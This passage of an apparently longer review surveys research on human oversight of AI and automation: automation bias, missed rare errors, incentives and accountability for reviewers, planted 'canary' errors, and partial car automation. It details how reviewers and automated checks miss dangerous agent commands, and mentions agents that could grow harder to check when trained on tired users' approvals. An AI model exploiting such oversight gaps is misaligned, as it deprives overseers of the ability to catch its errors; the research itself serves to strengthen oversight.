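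There is some evidence that people with a stake in a task are less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowdworkers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that did not find the bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work. But experts also know more, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of having a stake from that of expertise.

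The comparison with the automated check is also incomplete, because Anthropic reports how many dangerous commands each side stopped but not how many safe ones. A check that blocked every command would have scored 100 per cent. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it published a week before making auto mode the default on several plans. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that the check would still have let 11 per cent of the dangerous commands through. Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

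Overseers can also miss errors while working hard. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent produced correct code, code that visibly failed its checks, or code that passed its checks but had a silent defect. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have revealed the defect, and others found evidence of it but misread it. The study is small, but it supports Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should fail obviously. It also shows that a large amount of logged activity is weak evidence that an overseer took due care.

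### Harsh grades from an AI

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 1,339 working teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student exercise in their own subject, with its five answers marked correct or incorrect and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair grade was 8 and the proposal was too harsh. For the others, one answer was correct, so the fair grade was 2 and the proposal was too lenient. The experiment also randomly varied whether the proposal appeared to come from a colleague or an AI system. A teacher who saw that the grade was wrong could correct it fully or partly, whereas an approval prompt allows only yes or no.

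The teachers then gave their own grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points off. After a harsh proposal, teachers were 1.39 points off on average if they thought a colleague had made it, and 1.59 if they thought an AI had. After a lenient proposal, they were about 1.9 points off if they thought it came from a colleague and 1.8 if they thought it came from an AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

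The paper reports that harsh grades from an AI led to a 22 per cent larger error. This figure comes from a statistical model that adjusts for the teachers' subject, county and background, and corresponds to a difference of 0.30 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14 per cent. Either way, the AI label made a modest difference. It seems at least as important that, whoever had supposedly proposed the 5, the teachers' grades were well over a point off on average, even though the list in front of the teachers revealed the fair grade.

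The reason the label mattered is less clear. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers deferred to a harsh AI because they thought it competent, but they also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than a human colleague in both scenarios. In an interview with the science writer Eric Dolan (2026) for *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, Megalokonomou said that distrust had not made teachers more vigilant. The label's effect was clearest among teachers who were younger, had a higher degree or felt confident with technology, though the estimates for some of these groups overlap with those for other teachers. So an employer could not safely assume that staff who know AI well, or who dislike it, will check it better.

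The teachers' answers did not affect any student's real grade, and the only reward was a €0.50 donation to charity for each completed survey. Each teacher graded only one exercise, which was already marked. In a classroom, the right grade is often less obvious and teachers have less time. Dolan notes that this could make them either rely more on the AI or think harder for themselves.

In two experiments with physicians, an AI system wrongly classified fictitious patients as more or less sensitive to a treatment, while the physicians could see which patients recovered. According to Digital Health Insights, the physicians misjudged the treatment even when it had no effect, and they seemed no better at spotting the AI's errors than lay people in an earlier study.

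### Adjustments that reduce accuracy

The testers and teachers mostly corrected too little, but in *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), people intervened often and made the results slightly worse. The 292 participants, more than half of them students at the technical university ETH Zurich, predicted how American high-school students had ranked in a national maths test, using nine facts about each one, such as family background and favourite subject. They could take an estimate from a statistical model or from another person, and they knew that both were wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. The researchers randomly assigned 108 participants to submit the estimate unchanged and 184 to a group that could adjust it first.

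Participants chose the model over the person 66 per cent of the time when they could not change the estimate, and about 7 percentage points more often when they could. Those who could make changes adjusted 63 per cent of the estimates and felt more confident in the result. But their final predictions were off by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 for estimates that participants could not change. This difference was small but statistically significant.

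Participants adjusted the least accurate quarter of estimates less often than the rest (60 per cent against 64 per cent), and by less when they did adjust them, so the averages do not hide a tendency to fix large errors and leave small ones alone. The pattern was the same whether the estimate came from the model or from a person.

The likely reason is that participants could not recognise a large error. They saw the same nine facts that the model used, and nobody told them how earlier predictions had turned out. If a student did far better than the profile suggested, nothing in the profile would show it. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, participants had causal power without epistemic access. Low motivation is a less convincing explanation, because participants could earn up to 15 Swiss francs for an accurate prediction. Experts with information that the model lacked might have done better,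 but the experiment did not include any.

### Breast screening with AI

In mammography, people and AI can work well together on real patients. In Sweden's standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results of MASAI, a randomised trial of 105,934 women that compared this double reading with AI-supported reading. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

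The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The rate was 12 per cent lower with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 without it), but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The researchers set out to show that AI support was no more than 20 per cent worse, and the result meets that test but does not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers.

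Other measures give stronger evidence of a benefit. Screening found 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI support and 73.8 per cent without it. It correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of women without cancer in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that AI support also raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent.

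No group in the trial had AI alone, so MASAI cannot show how many of the AI's errors the radiologists corrected, or whether they improved on what the AI could have done alone. It does show that a well-designed pairing of radiologists and AI can match or beat two radiologists working without AI, in much less time. One risk of the design was that only one radiologist would look at a mammogram that showed cancer if the AI gave it a low score. The interval cancer results suggest that any harm from this was small or that gains elsewhere offset it.

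### Averages over many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Hedges' g expresses the difference in average performance in standard deviations, so that different tasks can be compared. A value of 0.2 is usually called small and 0.5 medium.

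In more than 95 per cent of these systems, a person made the final decision after input from an AI, so the results are directly relevant to keeping a human in the loop. The combination outperformed both the person and the AI when people were better than the AI on their own (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

In one of the experiments, people working with an AI did worse than the AI alone on one task and better than either alone on another, though the two AI systems were equally accurate. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. In identifying birds, the AI was also right 73 per cent of the time, but people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when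 the AI is wrong. If so, Bainbridge was right to doubt that people can check a machine that outperforms them.

The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found much the same pattern for generative AI across 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The studies differed in many other ways, so dividing the work may not be the cause, but MASAI also divided it, with the AI deciding which mammograms needed a second reader.

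*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports an exception to the average loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o alone answered 71 per cent of questions correctly, more than the average person did alone, and people working with it did better still. The pattern of their answers suggests that they weren't simply copying the model. GPT-4o is now an old model, and it left people plenty of room to improve on its answers.

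Laboratory experiments may also underestimate how well people can work with AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. A typical study gave participants 30 cases in a single session and never told them the right answers, so they had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Only 10 papers included such feedback. When the AI explained its outputs, people and AI together tended to do better than the better of the two alone if people also got feedback (g = 0.30), and worse if they did not (g = −0.31). The first estimate is uncertain, and no study had varied feedback within a single experiment, so it is not yet clear that feedback causes the improvement.

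Average accuracy is an imperfect measure of how well an overseer prevents accidents. An overseer who slightly lowers it could still be worth having if they stop the few errors that would kill someone. This is a reason to measure how often people catch severe errors. The results so far, from experiments with planted commands and inaccurate estimates, are poor.

### Rare errors

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe experiments in which people search images for a target. Making the target rarer, with nothing else changed, can raise the share that people miss from 10 per cent to 30 or 40 per cent. Radiologists and airport security officers show a similar pattern.

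*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports that mammogram readers missed cancers when 1 per cent of cases had cancer, but found those same cancers when 50 per cent did. The readers saw the low-prevalence cases during what they believed was their real work and the high-prevalence cases in an obvious laboratory exercise, so if anything, they should have been more motivated when they missed more. This casts doubt on the idea that people will catch rare errors if they care enough.

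The usual explanation is that people can see the target as well as before but demand stronger evidence before they report it. Signal detection theory, the mathematics of deciding whether a signal is present, shows why this can be reasonable. Let p be the share of cases that contain an error, M the cost of missing one and F the cost of a false alarm. Someone who wants to keep total costs down should report an error only if the evidence is more likely to arise from an error than from a correct output by a factor of at least

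((1 − p)/p) × (F/M).

If misses and false alarms are equally bad, this factor is 1 when half of the cases contain errors and 99 when 1 per cent do. When errors are rare, an overseer who tries to be right as often as possible will therefore miss many of them. At the 1 per cent rate, the factor returns to 1 if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Penalising misses could in principle have this effect, but it would also lead the overseer to raise more false alarms.

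Another way to change the balance is to have a machine filter the cases first. Suppose 100 of 100,000 commands are dangerous, and an automated check flags 89 of them along with 1 per cent of the safe ones. A person who reviews only the flagged commands sees 1,088, of which about 8 per cent are dangerous, compared with 0.1 per cent without the filter. The reviewer therefore has far fewer prompts to read and much more reason to read each one, but nobody looks at the 11 dangerous commands that the check missed.

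In experiments cited by Caruso and colleagues, people missed more rare targets when they were told after each case whether they were right. In one experiment on spotting road hazards, the effect of rarity appeared only when people got this feedback. These results need not contradict Berger and colleagues. Feedback can teach people where an AI is weak if it is often wrong, but it mostly confirms that there was nothing to find when the AI is almost never wrong.

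### Time and effort

Catching an error usually takes longer than accepting an output. In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had extracted from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. They were less likely to correct wrong figures when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI (summarised in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). A form that requires people to correct any figure they reject, but lets them accept a wrong one with a single click, therefore makes oversight worse, even if its designer meant to encourage care.

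People also decide how much checking a task deserves. In interviews with 12 regular users of generative AI, Dissanayake and colleagues heard that time pressure, low stakes and a run of good results all led people to check less. Some did this on purpose, while others noticed they were doing it only when something went visibly wrong, such as an AI citing an article that did not exist.

In the account of visual search that Caruso and colleagues describe, people tend to give up sooner when targets are rare. A deployer can give them more time, but that may not help if they stop looking before it runs out. In the MASAI trial, radiologists instead gave a second reading only to mammograms the AI had marked as high risk, so they did far fewer readings in total.

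### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

The teachers saw the proposed grade before they gave their own, and Sele and Chugunova's participants found the estimate already filled in. Both designs encourage people to start from the machine's answer and adjust it slightly. An overseer who forms a judgment first can compare the machine's answer with their own.

Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested whether people catch the errors of software that highlights suspicious areas on mammograms. Some participants saw the highlights as soon as the image appeared, while others searched the image themselves before the highlights came up. Searching first led to fewer missed cancers overall without increasing false alarms. In another version, participants could choose whether to see the highlights, and few chose to see them.

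In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public and cadets at West Point, the American military academy, also made an identification before an AI system gave its advice. The researchers recorded automation bias when someone switched from their first answer to an incorrect recommendation. The rate was 9.0 per cent for the public and 3.9 per cent for the cadets. These rates are low compared with the share of testers who approved a dangerous command, but the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. The design also could not measure how often people miss a problem that the AI never mentions.

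People who must make their own judgment before seeing the machine's lose much of the labour saving it was supposed to provide. A radiologist can still read a scan before looking at the software's marks, because reading scans is already the job. But a programmer who had to work out every command before seeing the coding agent's version would hardly need the agent.

People also have to combine the machine's judgment with their own. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists AI predictions in some cases and extra information about the patient in others. The extra information improved their performance on average, but the AI predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they could see for themselves. If the same shadow on a scan misleads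 both the radiologist and the AI, their agreement is not extra evidence, though it may feel like it. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can avoid these mistakes, most cases should go to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist assisted by AI.

### Different mistakes

A person checking a machine's work helps only by catching errors the machine misses. The chance that both miss an error is the chance that the machine misses it, multiplied by the chance that the person misses an error the machine has missed. The person may be much more likely to miss these errors than their overall record suggests, because errors the machine misses may be hard for anyone to catch.

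In the experiment with planted commands, testers refused 137 of the 937 commands that the automated check blocked, or about 15 per cent, but only six of the 116 that it allowed, or about 5 per cent. Adding a tester to the check would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943. Six refusals are too few for a precise estimate, but there is no sign that the testers were good at spotting what the check missed.

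Mammography looks more promising. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* tested the software version used in MASAI on past mammograms. The software gave its highest risk score to 45 per cent of interval cancers, which screening had missed, but did not give that score to about 13 per cent of the cancers that screening had found. The software and the original screening therefore each picked up some cancers that the other might have missed. Radiologists can use a high score to decide where another look is worthwhile, though they may still miss the cancer.

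In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as a third reader. If its risk score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, this did better than conventional reading. The arrangement takes more of the radiologists' time than MASAI's, but the AI's result can't sway a radiologist against a correct finding before they have made it.

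People are most likely to catch errors that the machine misses when they have information that the machine lacks. The extra patient information in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment was one example. Another would be a programmer's knowledge that a folder marked "old" holds the only copy of a customer's records. The hired testers had no such knowledge because they worked in an environment built for the study.

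## Controlled experiments on incentives and on ways of helping overseers

The testers who approved a planted command had nothing at stake, so perhaps they missed it because they had little reason to look. If so, overseers should catch more errors when they have more to gain or lose. Researchers have tested this by paying people for accuracy and by telling them they will have to answer for their work.

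An incentive can make overseers work harder, for instance by opening a file before approving a command that deletes it. It can also make them better at telling good outputs from bad ones, or make them defensive, so that they choose whichever decision is least likely to get them blamed. A rise in the number of errors caught does not show which of these happened, since an overseer who rejects everything catches every error.

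### Answering for one's decisions

Much of the early work on automation bias used simulated flights. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students steered a symbol with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Over about an hour, the students had to respond to 100 events. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events, and they knew that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

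The aid failed to announce six events. Students who had the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.92 of them on average. They underestimated how often it announced events, guessing about 81 per cent when the true figure was 94 per cent. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

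In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested whether people make fewer of these errors when they expect to have to justify themselves. Participants held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias. What people are held accountable for matters, because someone who must answer only for speed has no reason to stop and check a gauge.

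The result did not carry over to professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, put airline pilots through similar situations in a flight simulator and found that making them accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. The experiment may have made little difference because pilots already expect to answer for how they fly.

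Accountability may help most when a machine is often wrong. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was either 60 or 80 per cent reliable. Students with the worse aid made more errors, but not if they were held accountable. An aid that is wrong 40 per cent of the time gives a careful person many more errors to catch than most systems that companies use. More recently, Le and Kunz ran six experiments with 1,370 participants and traced employees' failure to check AI output, even when it contained systematic errors, to a lack of accountability for monitoring it.

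The effect of accountability also depends on whether people know what their audience wants and when they learn they will be held accountable. Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of a 1985 review by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, explains that people tend to think more carefully if they don't know what their audience wants to hear. If they do know, the easiest response is to say it. A reviewer whose manager obviously wants quick approvals might therefore respond to accountability by approving more. In an experiment with evidence from a murder trial, accountability improved people's thinking only if they knew about it before they saw the evidence. An investigation after an accident cannot improve the decision that caused it, though it may influence the next one.

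Employers can hold people accountable for their results or for how they reached them. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* followed more than 1,000 forecasters for ten months and found that holding them accountable for accurate forecasts improved accuracy more than holding them accountable for good reasoning. But forecasters eventually find out what happened, while an overseer may never learn of an error they approved. Results are also weak evidence about an individual when errors are rare. If one output in 1,000 is wrong on average, someone who approves 1,000 outputs without reading them has about a 37 per cent chance of approving no errors.

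### Paying for accuracy

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they gain from it. To test this, they asked 114 people to find which of four exits led out of a large maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right about 80 per cent of the time. Each person earned 1 cent per correct answer on some mazes and 50 cents on others. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions at the higher rate.

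Half the participants also saw the AI's proposed route drawn on the maze, so that a wrong route visibly passed through a wall. Showing the route had a larger effect than the fiftyfold rise in pay (2.47 compared with 0.93 in the paper's statistical models). In an exploratory test with 15 people, the software also changed the colour of the route after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. That design would be hard to copy, because software that can tell when a route crosses a wall could reject it without asking anyone. The drawn routes also always revealed the AI's mistakes, whereas an AI's explanation of its own work may not.

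Bonuses do not always make people better at checking the accuracy of AI outputs. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found no significant improvement, whether or not people had AI assistance. Unassisted people were right 67.3 per cent of the time without a bonus and 68.9 per cent with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, unassisted people who could earn a bonus did better on the items that the AI model got wrong. An overseer is most useful on those items, so the overall average may understate the bonus's benefit.

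A bonus can also reward the wrong thing. In the model from *When Thinking Pays Off*, a person accepts the AI's answer if

A ≥ H − e/(g + b)

where A is the AI's chance of being right, H is the person's own chance, e is the cost of working out the answer, g is the reward for a correct decision and b is the penalty for a wrong one. If the effort is worth 1p to the person and g + b is 10p, they will accept the AI's answer even when it is 10 percentage points less likely to be right than their own. If g + b is £10, they will tolerate a gap of only 0.1 points. An employer can also close the gap with a bonus of e/H for each correct answer that the person works out alone. For someone who is right 80 per cent of the time, that is 1.25p.

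The researchers then tested bonuses on 180 people who had to identify 30 distorted photographs. Everyone could earn at most £1.80 and could see roughly how confident the AI was.

- **No bonus.** Participants earned 6p for each correct answer, whether or not they relied on the AI.
- **Fixed bonus.** They earned 3p for a correct answer and another 3p if they had chosen to work it out themselves.
- **Targeted bonus.** They earned 3p for a correct answer and another 6p for working it out themselves, but only when the AI had low confidence.

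The targeted bonus made people less likely to follow wrong advice and improved their joint results with the AI. The fixed bonus led people to pursue the bonus at the expense of accuracy, since it paid them to work alone even when the AI was more likely to be right. But the targeted bonus depends on the AI having low confidence when it is likely to be wrong, so it gives overseers no extra reason to check mistakes the AI makes with high confidence.

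### Better AI and less attention

Athey, Bryan and Gans predicted that people would make less effort as AI became more reliable. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested a similar theory by hiring 181 professional recruiters to judge job applicants' mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so each had a right answer. Recruiters had either no AI or one that was nearly perfect, right about 85 per cent of the time, or right about 75 per cent of the time, and they knew how good their AI was. Everyone could earn the same bonus of up to $20 for accuracy, so the experiment varied the quality of the AI but not the reward for care.

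Recruiters spent about 20 seconds on each application without AI, 19 with the better AI and 30 with the worse one. They also followed the better AI more often. This supports the prediction about effort, but the effect on accuracy is much less clear. Without AI, recruiters were correct about 72 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent with the better AI and 75 per cent with the worse one. The one-point difference between the two AI groups could easily be due to chance. On a ten-point measure that also took account of recruiters' confidence, those with the worse AI scored about 0.2 points higher than those with the better one, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

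In Dell'Acqua's figures, recruiters with the better AI did slightly better than those with no AI. The study has become better known for the stronger claim that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with none, which the figures don't support. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes this claim from a popular book by Ethan Mollick.

A recruiter who copied the better AI would have been right about 85 per cent of the time. The recruiters were right 74 per cent of the time, so they must have overridden correct recommendations in at least 11 per cent of cases. Even those who knew that their AI was right more than 99 per cent of the time made the correct decision in only about 85 per cent of cases, so they too would have been more accurate if they had copied it.

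Dell'Acqua assumes in the theoretical model that a person who makes the effort always decides correctly. Under that assumption, a less accurate AI can be worth having because it keeps people alert. The assumption did not hold for recruiters who were right 72 per cent of the time without help. Dell'Acqua suggests that stronger incentives might also keep people attentive, but incentives would help only if attentive people could spot the AI's mistakes.

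### Rewards, penalties and defensive decisions

An overseer rewarded for accuracy may do the opposite of one penalised for missed errors. Suppose an overseer reviews 1,000 outputs, of which 10 are wrong. By checking carefully, they can pick out 40 suspicious outputs, eight of which are wrong. The table shows what they would gain or lose, in pounds, under three payment schemes.

| Scheme | Approve everything | Reject the 40 suspicious outputs | Reject everything |
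|---|---|---|---|
| £1 for each correct decision | +990 | +966 | +10 |
| £20 fine for each missed error | −200 | −40 | 0 |
| £20 fine for each missed error and £1 for each needless rejection | −200 | −72 | −990 |

An overseer rewarded for accuracy does best to approve everything, and one fined only for missed errors does best to reject everything. Neither needs to read the outputs, and making the reward or the fine ten times larger would not change that. Only the third scheme pays the overseer to tell good outputs from bad. Careful checking then saves them £128 compared with approving everything, so it is worthwhile if they value the effort at less than about 13p per output.

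Real incentives are often as one-sided as the first two. Courts sanction lawyers who file citations invented by AI, which penalizes missed errors, while a daily target for finished tasks penalizes time spent on rejections. An overseer who faces both may respond mainly to the one that is enforced more strictly.

Blame can have a similar effect even when no money is involved. *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interaction* (2022) concludes that managers and other observers may hold people responsible for bad outcomes even when they were right to trust the system. It also warns that people who work with far more capable systems may intervene more than necessary and make the results worse. An overseer who expects blame for doing nothing has another reason to intervene. If they expect to have to justify each intervention, as Sterz and colleagues suggest, they may hold back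 instead.

In these experiments, modest rewards and social pressure sometimes made people more careful. But no participant risked anything as serious as losing a job or being sued, so the results don't show how people behave when one missed error could ruin them. The example in the table suggests that large penalties could make one-sided incentives more harmful, because people would try harder to avoid the outcome that gets them punished.

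### Making people think before they accept

A company can also change the overseer's task instead of raising the stakes. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that developers and deployers should take overseers' attention and skill as seriously as an AI agent's abilities, because overseeing agents weakens the abilities it requires. Their reasoning is much like Bainbridge's. They also worry about a feedback loop in which tired users approve plans that are confident and easy to skim, the developer trains the agent on those approvals, and the next version can become harder to check.

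It is a position paper, so it draws on earlier research and does not test its own proposals. The proposals cover how the developer designs the agent and how the deployer organises the work.

Some proposals make accepting an output less automatic, for example by having the overseer first record their own decision or say what evidence would change their mind. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 people, who had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, ask to see it, or wait for it to appear. Participants using these measures accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the AI's suggestions with ordinary explanations. Similarly, Kunar found that people missed fewer cancers when they searched a mammogram before the software marked it.

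However, Buçinca and colleagues found that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. A developer competing for users therefore has a reason to leave these designs out, so a deployer may have to insist on them. The designs also helped people who enjoy demanding thinking more than they helped others.

When errors are rare, forced pauses can add a lot of waiting time per error. If one approval prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and each requires a ten-second wait, users wait a total of nearly three hours per dangerous command. This might be acceptable for payments or deletions, but it would be a poor use of time for commands that only read a file. Pauses also don't help users who look at another screen while they wait.

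### Planted errors

A deployer can test overseers by planting known errors among the machine's outputs, as the vendor did with the 1,053 testers. Mitchell and colleagues call these errors canaries and suggest that an overseer who misses one should get a break, a different task or more training. A planted error must be harmless if someone approves it, which is easy to ensure for a command in a test environment but harder for a real patient's scan.

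Planted errors may also improve performance by making errors more common. If they raise the share of wrong outputs from 0.1 per cent to 5 per cent, the signal detection formula for rare errors implies that an overseer should act on evidence about 50 times weaker, which also leads to more false alarms.

Experiments on visual search give this idea some support. *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues, 2007) tested several ways to stop people missing rare targets, and most failed. A short period of retraining with frequent targets and full feedback did work, and people kept looking for weaker signs when targets became rare again. The benefit may be smaller for programmers reviewing commands, because they have to understand what each command would do rather than search an image for an object.

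Planted errors also make it practical to reward accuracy. The deployer knows which outputs it altered, so it can pay overseers for catching those and deduct something for needless rejections, without waiting years for enough real errors. It needs to plant a reasonable number, because an overseer who catches 40 out of 50 could still have a true catch rate about 11 percentage points above or below the observed 80%. The planted errors must resemble real ones, or overseers will learn to tell when they are being tested.

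Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may start working to improve the measurement instead of doing the job well. For example, if a deployer tracks how long each review takes, reviewers may leave the page open longer. Testing whether reviewers catch planted errors is harder to game, but it covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

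### Fewer decisions and shorter shifts

Another proposal is to ask people for fewer decisions. An agent could finish a whole piece of work and then show all the changes together. A programmer who spends five seconds on each of 200 prompts could, in the same total time, spend 100 seconds on each of ten larger reviews. The programmer could also see how the changes fit together, which is difficult when they arrive one at a time.

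The drawback is that the agent has already acted by the time the review begins. This does little harm if it worked on a copy of the files, but reviewers cannot reverse a payment or restore a deleted database. Mitchell and colleagues also propose limiting what an agent may do without approval. The two ideas work best together, with overseers reviewing easily reversible changes in batches and approving each of the few others separately.

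If overseers choose which outputs to check, they may all skip the long, tedious ones, where an error is easiest to miss. In the grading workshops that Faas and colleagues ran, participants preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or review borderline cases, but some also liked to concentrate on answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade.

To reduce fatigue, Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks, including versions of the same task with and without AI. Rotation might also preserve skill, as Bainbridge hoped regular manual practice would. But rotation alone cannot make people perform better than they do when fresh, and even early in a session the testers approved about five in six of the planted commands.

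The two new proposals are to track whether reviewers ask for more information as the stakes rise and whether an agent's writing becomes easier to skim as its user tires. Mitchell and colleagues offer no data on either. They argue plausibly that no single measure is enough, but they do not show how much a combination would achieve or cost.

### What incentives can buy

To catch an error, an overseer has to check the output and then recognise what is wrong with it. For example, an overseer who properly checks 20 per cent of outputs and recognises 40 per cent of the errors in them would catch 8 per cent of all errors. A bonus that persuaded them to check everything would raise this to 40 per cent, and a larger bonus could not raise it more. A better display that let them recognise 80 per cent of errors would raise the figure to 16 per cent without the bonus and to 80 per cent with it. Incentives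 therefore help most when overseers can already recognise the errors in what they check.

This helps to explain the mixed results. Incentives helped when people could find the right answer by making an effort, as with the mazes and the simulated flight instruments. Sele and Chugunova also paid for accuracy, but their participants lacked the information to recognise a large error. An incentive helps an overseer who lacks information only if they can get it. A programmer with something to lose may ask a colleague whether a folder is safe to delete, provided the deployer allows time to ask.

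Attention is harder to improve with incentives. The flight experiments suggest that people who are held accountable can stay more alert, but in Skitka's version of the task something needed a response about every 40 seconds. Bainbridge was concerned with much quieter displays, which even motivated people cannot watch for long. An incentive could persuade them to admit that they are tired, but only if they don't lose pay for it.

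The deployer decides how long overseers watch, how many outputs they review and whether anyone plants errors to keep them in practice. A bonus for catching planted errors might therefore achieve more if it went to the manager who schedules them.

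## Data from systems in use: cars, coding agents and clinics

The participants in most experiments worked briefly on tasks that mattered little to them. Drivers, programmers and doctors use semi-autonomous systems for years, and an error they miss can injure someone. Records of this use show what happens under those conditions, but who used a system, and when, was not random. People who buy a car with partial automation may be more careful than other drivers, and they may switch the feature on only where driving is easy. Either could lower their crash rate even if the feature had no effect.

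Records also leave out most of what a good overseer does. For example, an insurer's database lists crashes but not the times a driver prevented one by braking.

### Partial automation in private cars

Much of the evidence on Level 2 cars comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI). IIHS (2024) reports an HLDI comparison of insurance claims for cars of the same make with different equipment. Nissan Rogues with collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8 per cent fewer claims for damage to other vehicles. Rogues that also had partial automation did no better. BMWs and Minis with warning and braking had 13 per cent fewer such claims, and those with adaptive cruise control had 25 per cent fewer. Those with partial automation showed no statistically significant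 further reduction.

These data do not show whether the feature was on, or on what kind of road the crash happened. Drivers use partial automation mostly on motorways, so a benefit there could be hidden by thousands of low-speed crashes in town. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS therefore used police reports from 17 states and counted only the kinds of crash the feature might prevent. The feature at first looked useful, because Rogues with partial automation had 62 per cent fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with no crash avoidance features, compared with 54 per cent fewer for Rogues that had everything except lane centring.

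But the apparent benefit was just as large on slower roads, where drivers have little reason to switch the feature on, and it was greatest in the dark. Cicchino found that the Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have better headlights, which by themselves cut single-vehicle crashes at night by about 15 per cent. The headlights probably explain part of the difference, and the kind of person who buys the more expensive car may explain some of the rest. A difference in how cautious the buyers are would be much harder to detect than the effect of headlights, which researchers could look for in crashes at night.

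The paper *Convenience or safety system?* finds "no convincing evidence" that partial automation prevents crashes. The cars in the study were five to eleven years old, so newer systems may do better.

The evidence for automatic emergency braking is far stronger. According to IIHS's *Advanced driver assistance*, collision warning with automatic braking halves rear-end crashes, while a warning alone reduces them by 27 per cent. With emergency braking, the person drives and the machine corrects their errors. Partial automation reverses these roles. The first arrangement unsurprisingly works better, since a machine can monitor an empty road for hours without getting worse at it. Emergency braking is also easier to study, because most drivers leave it on all the time.

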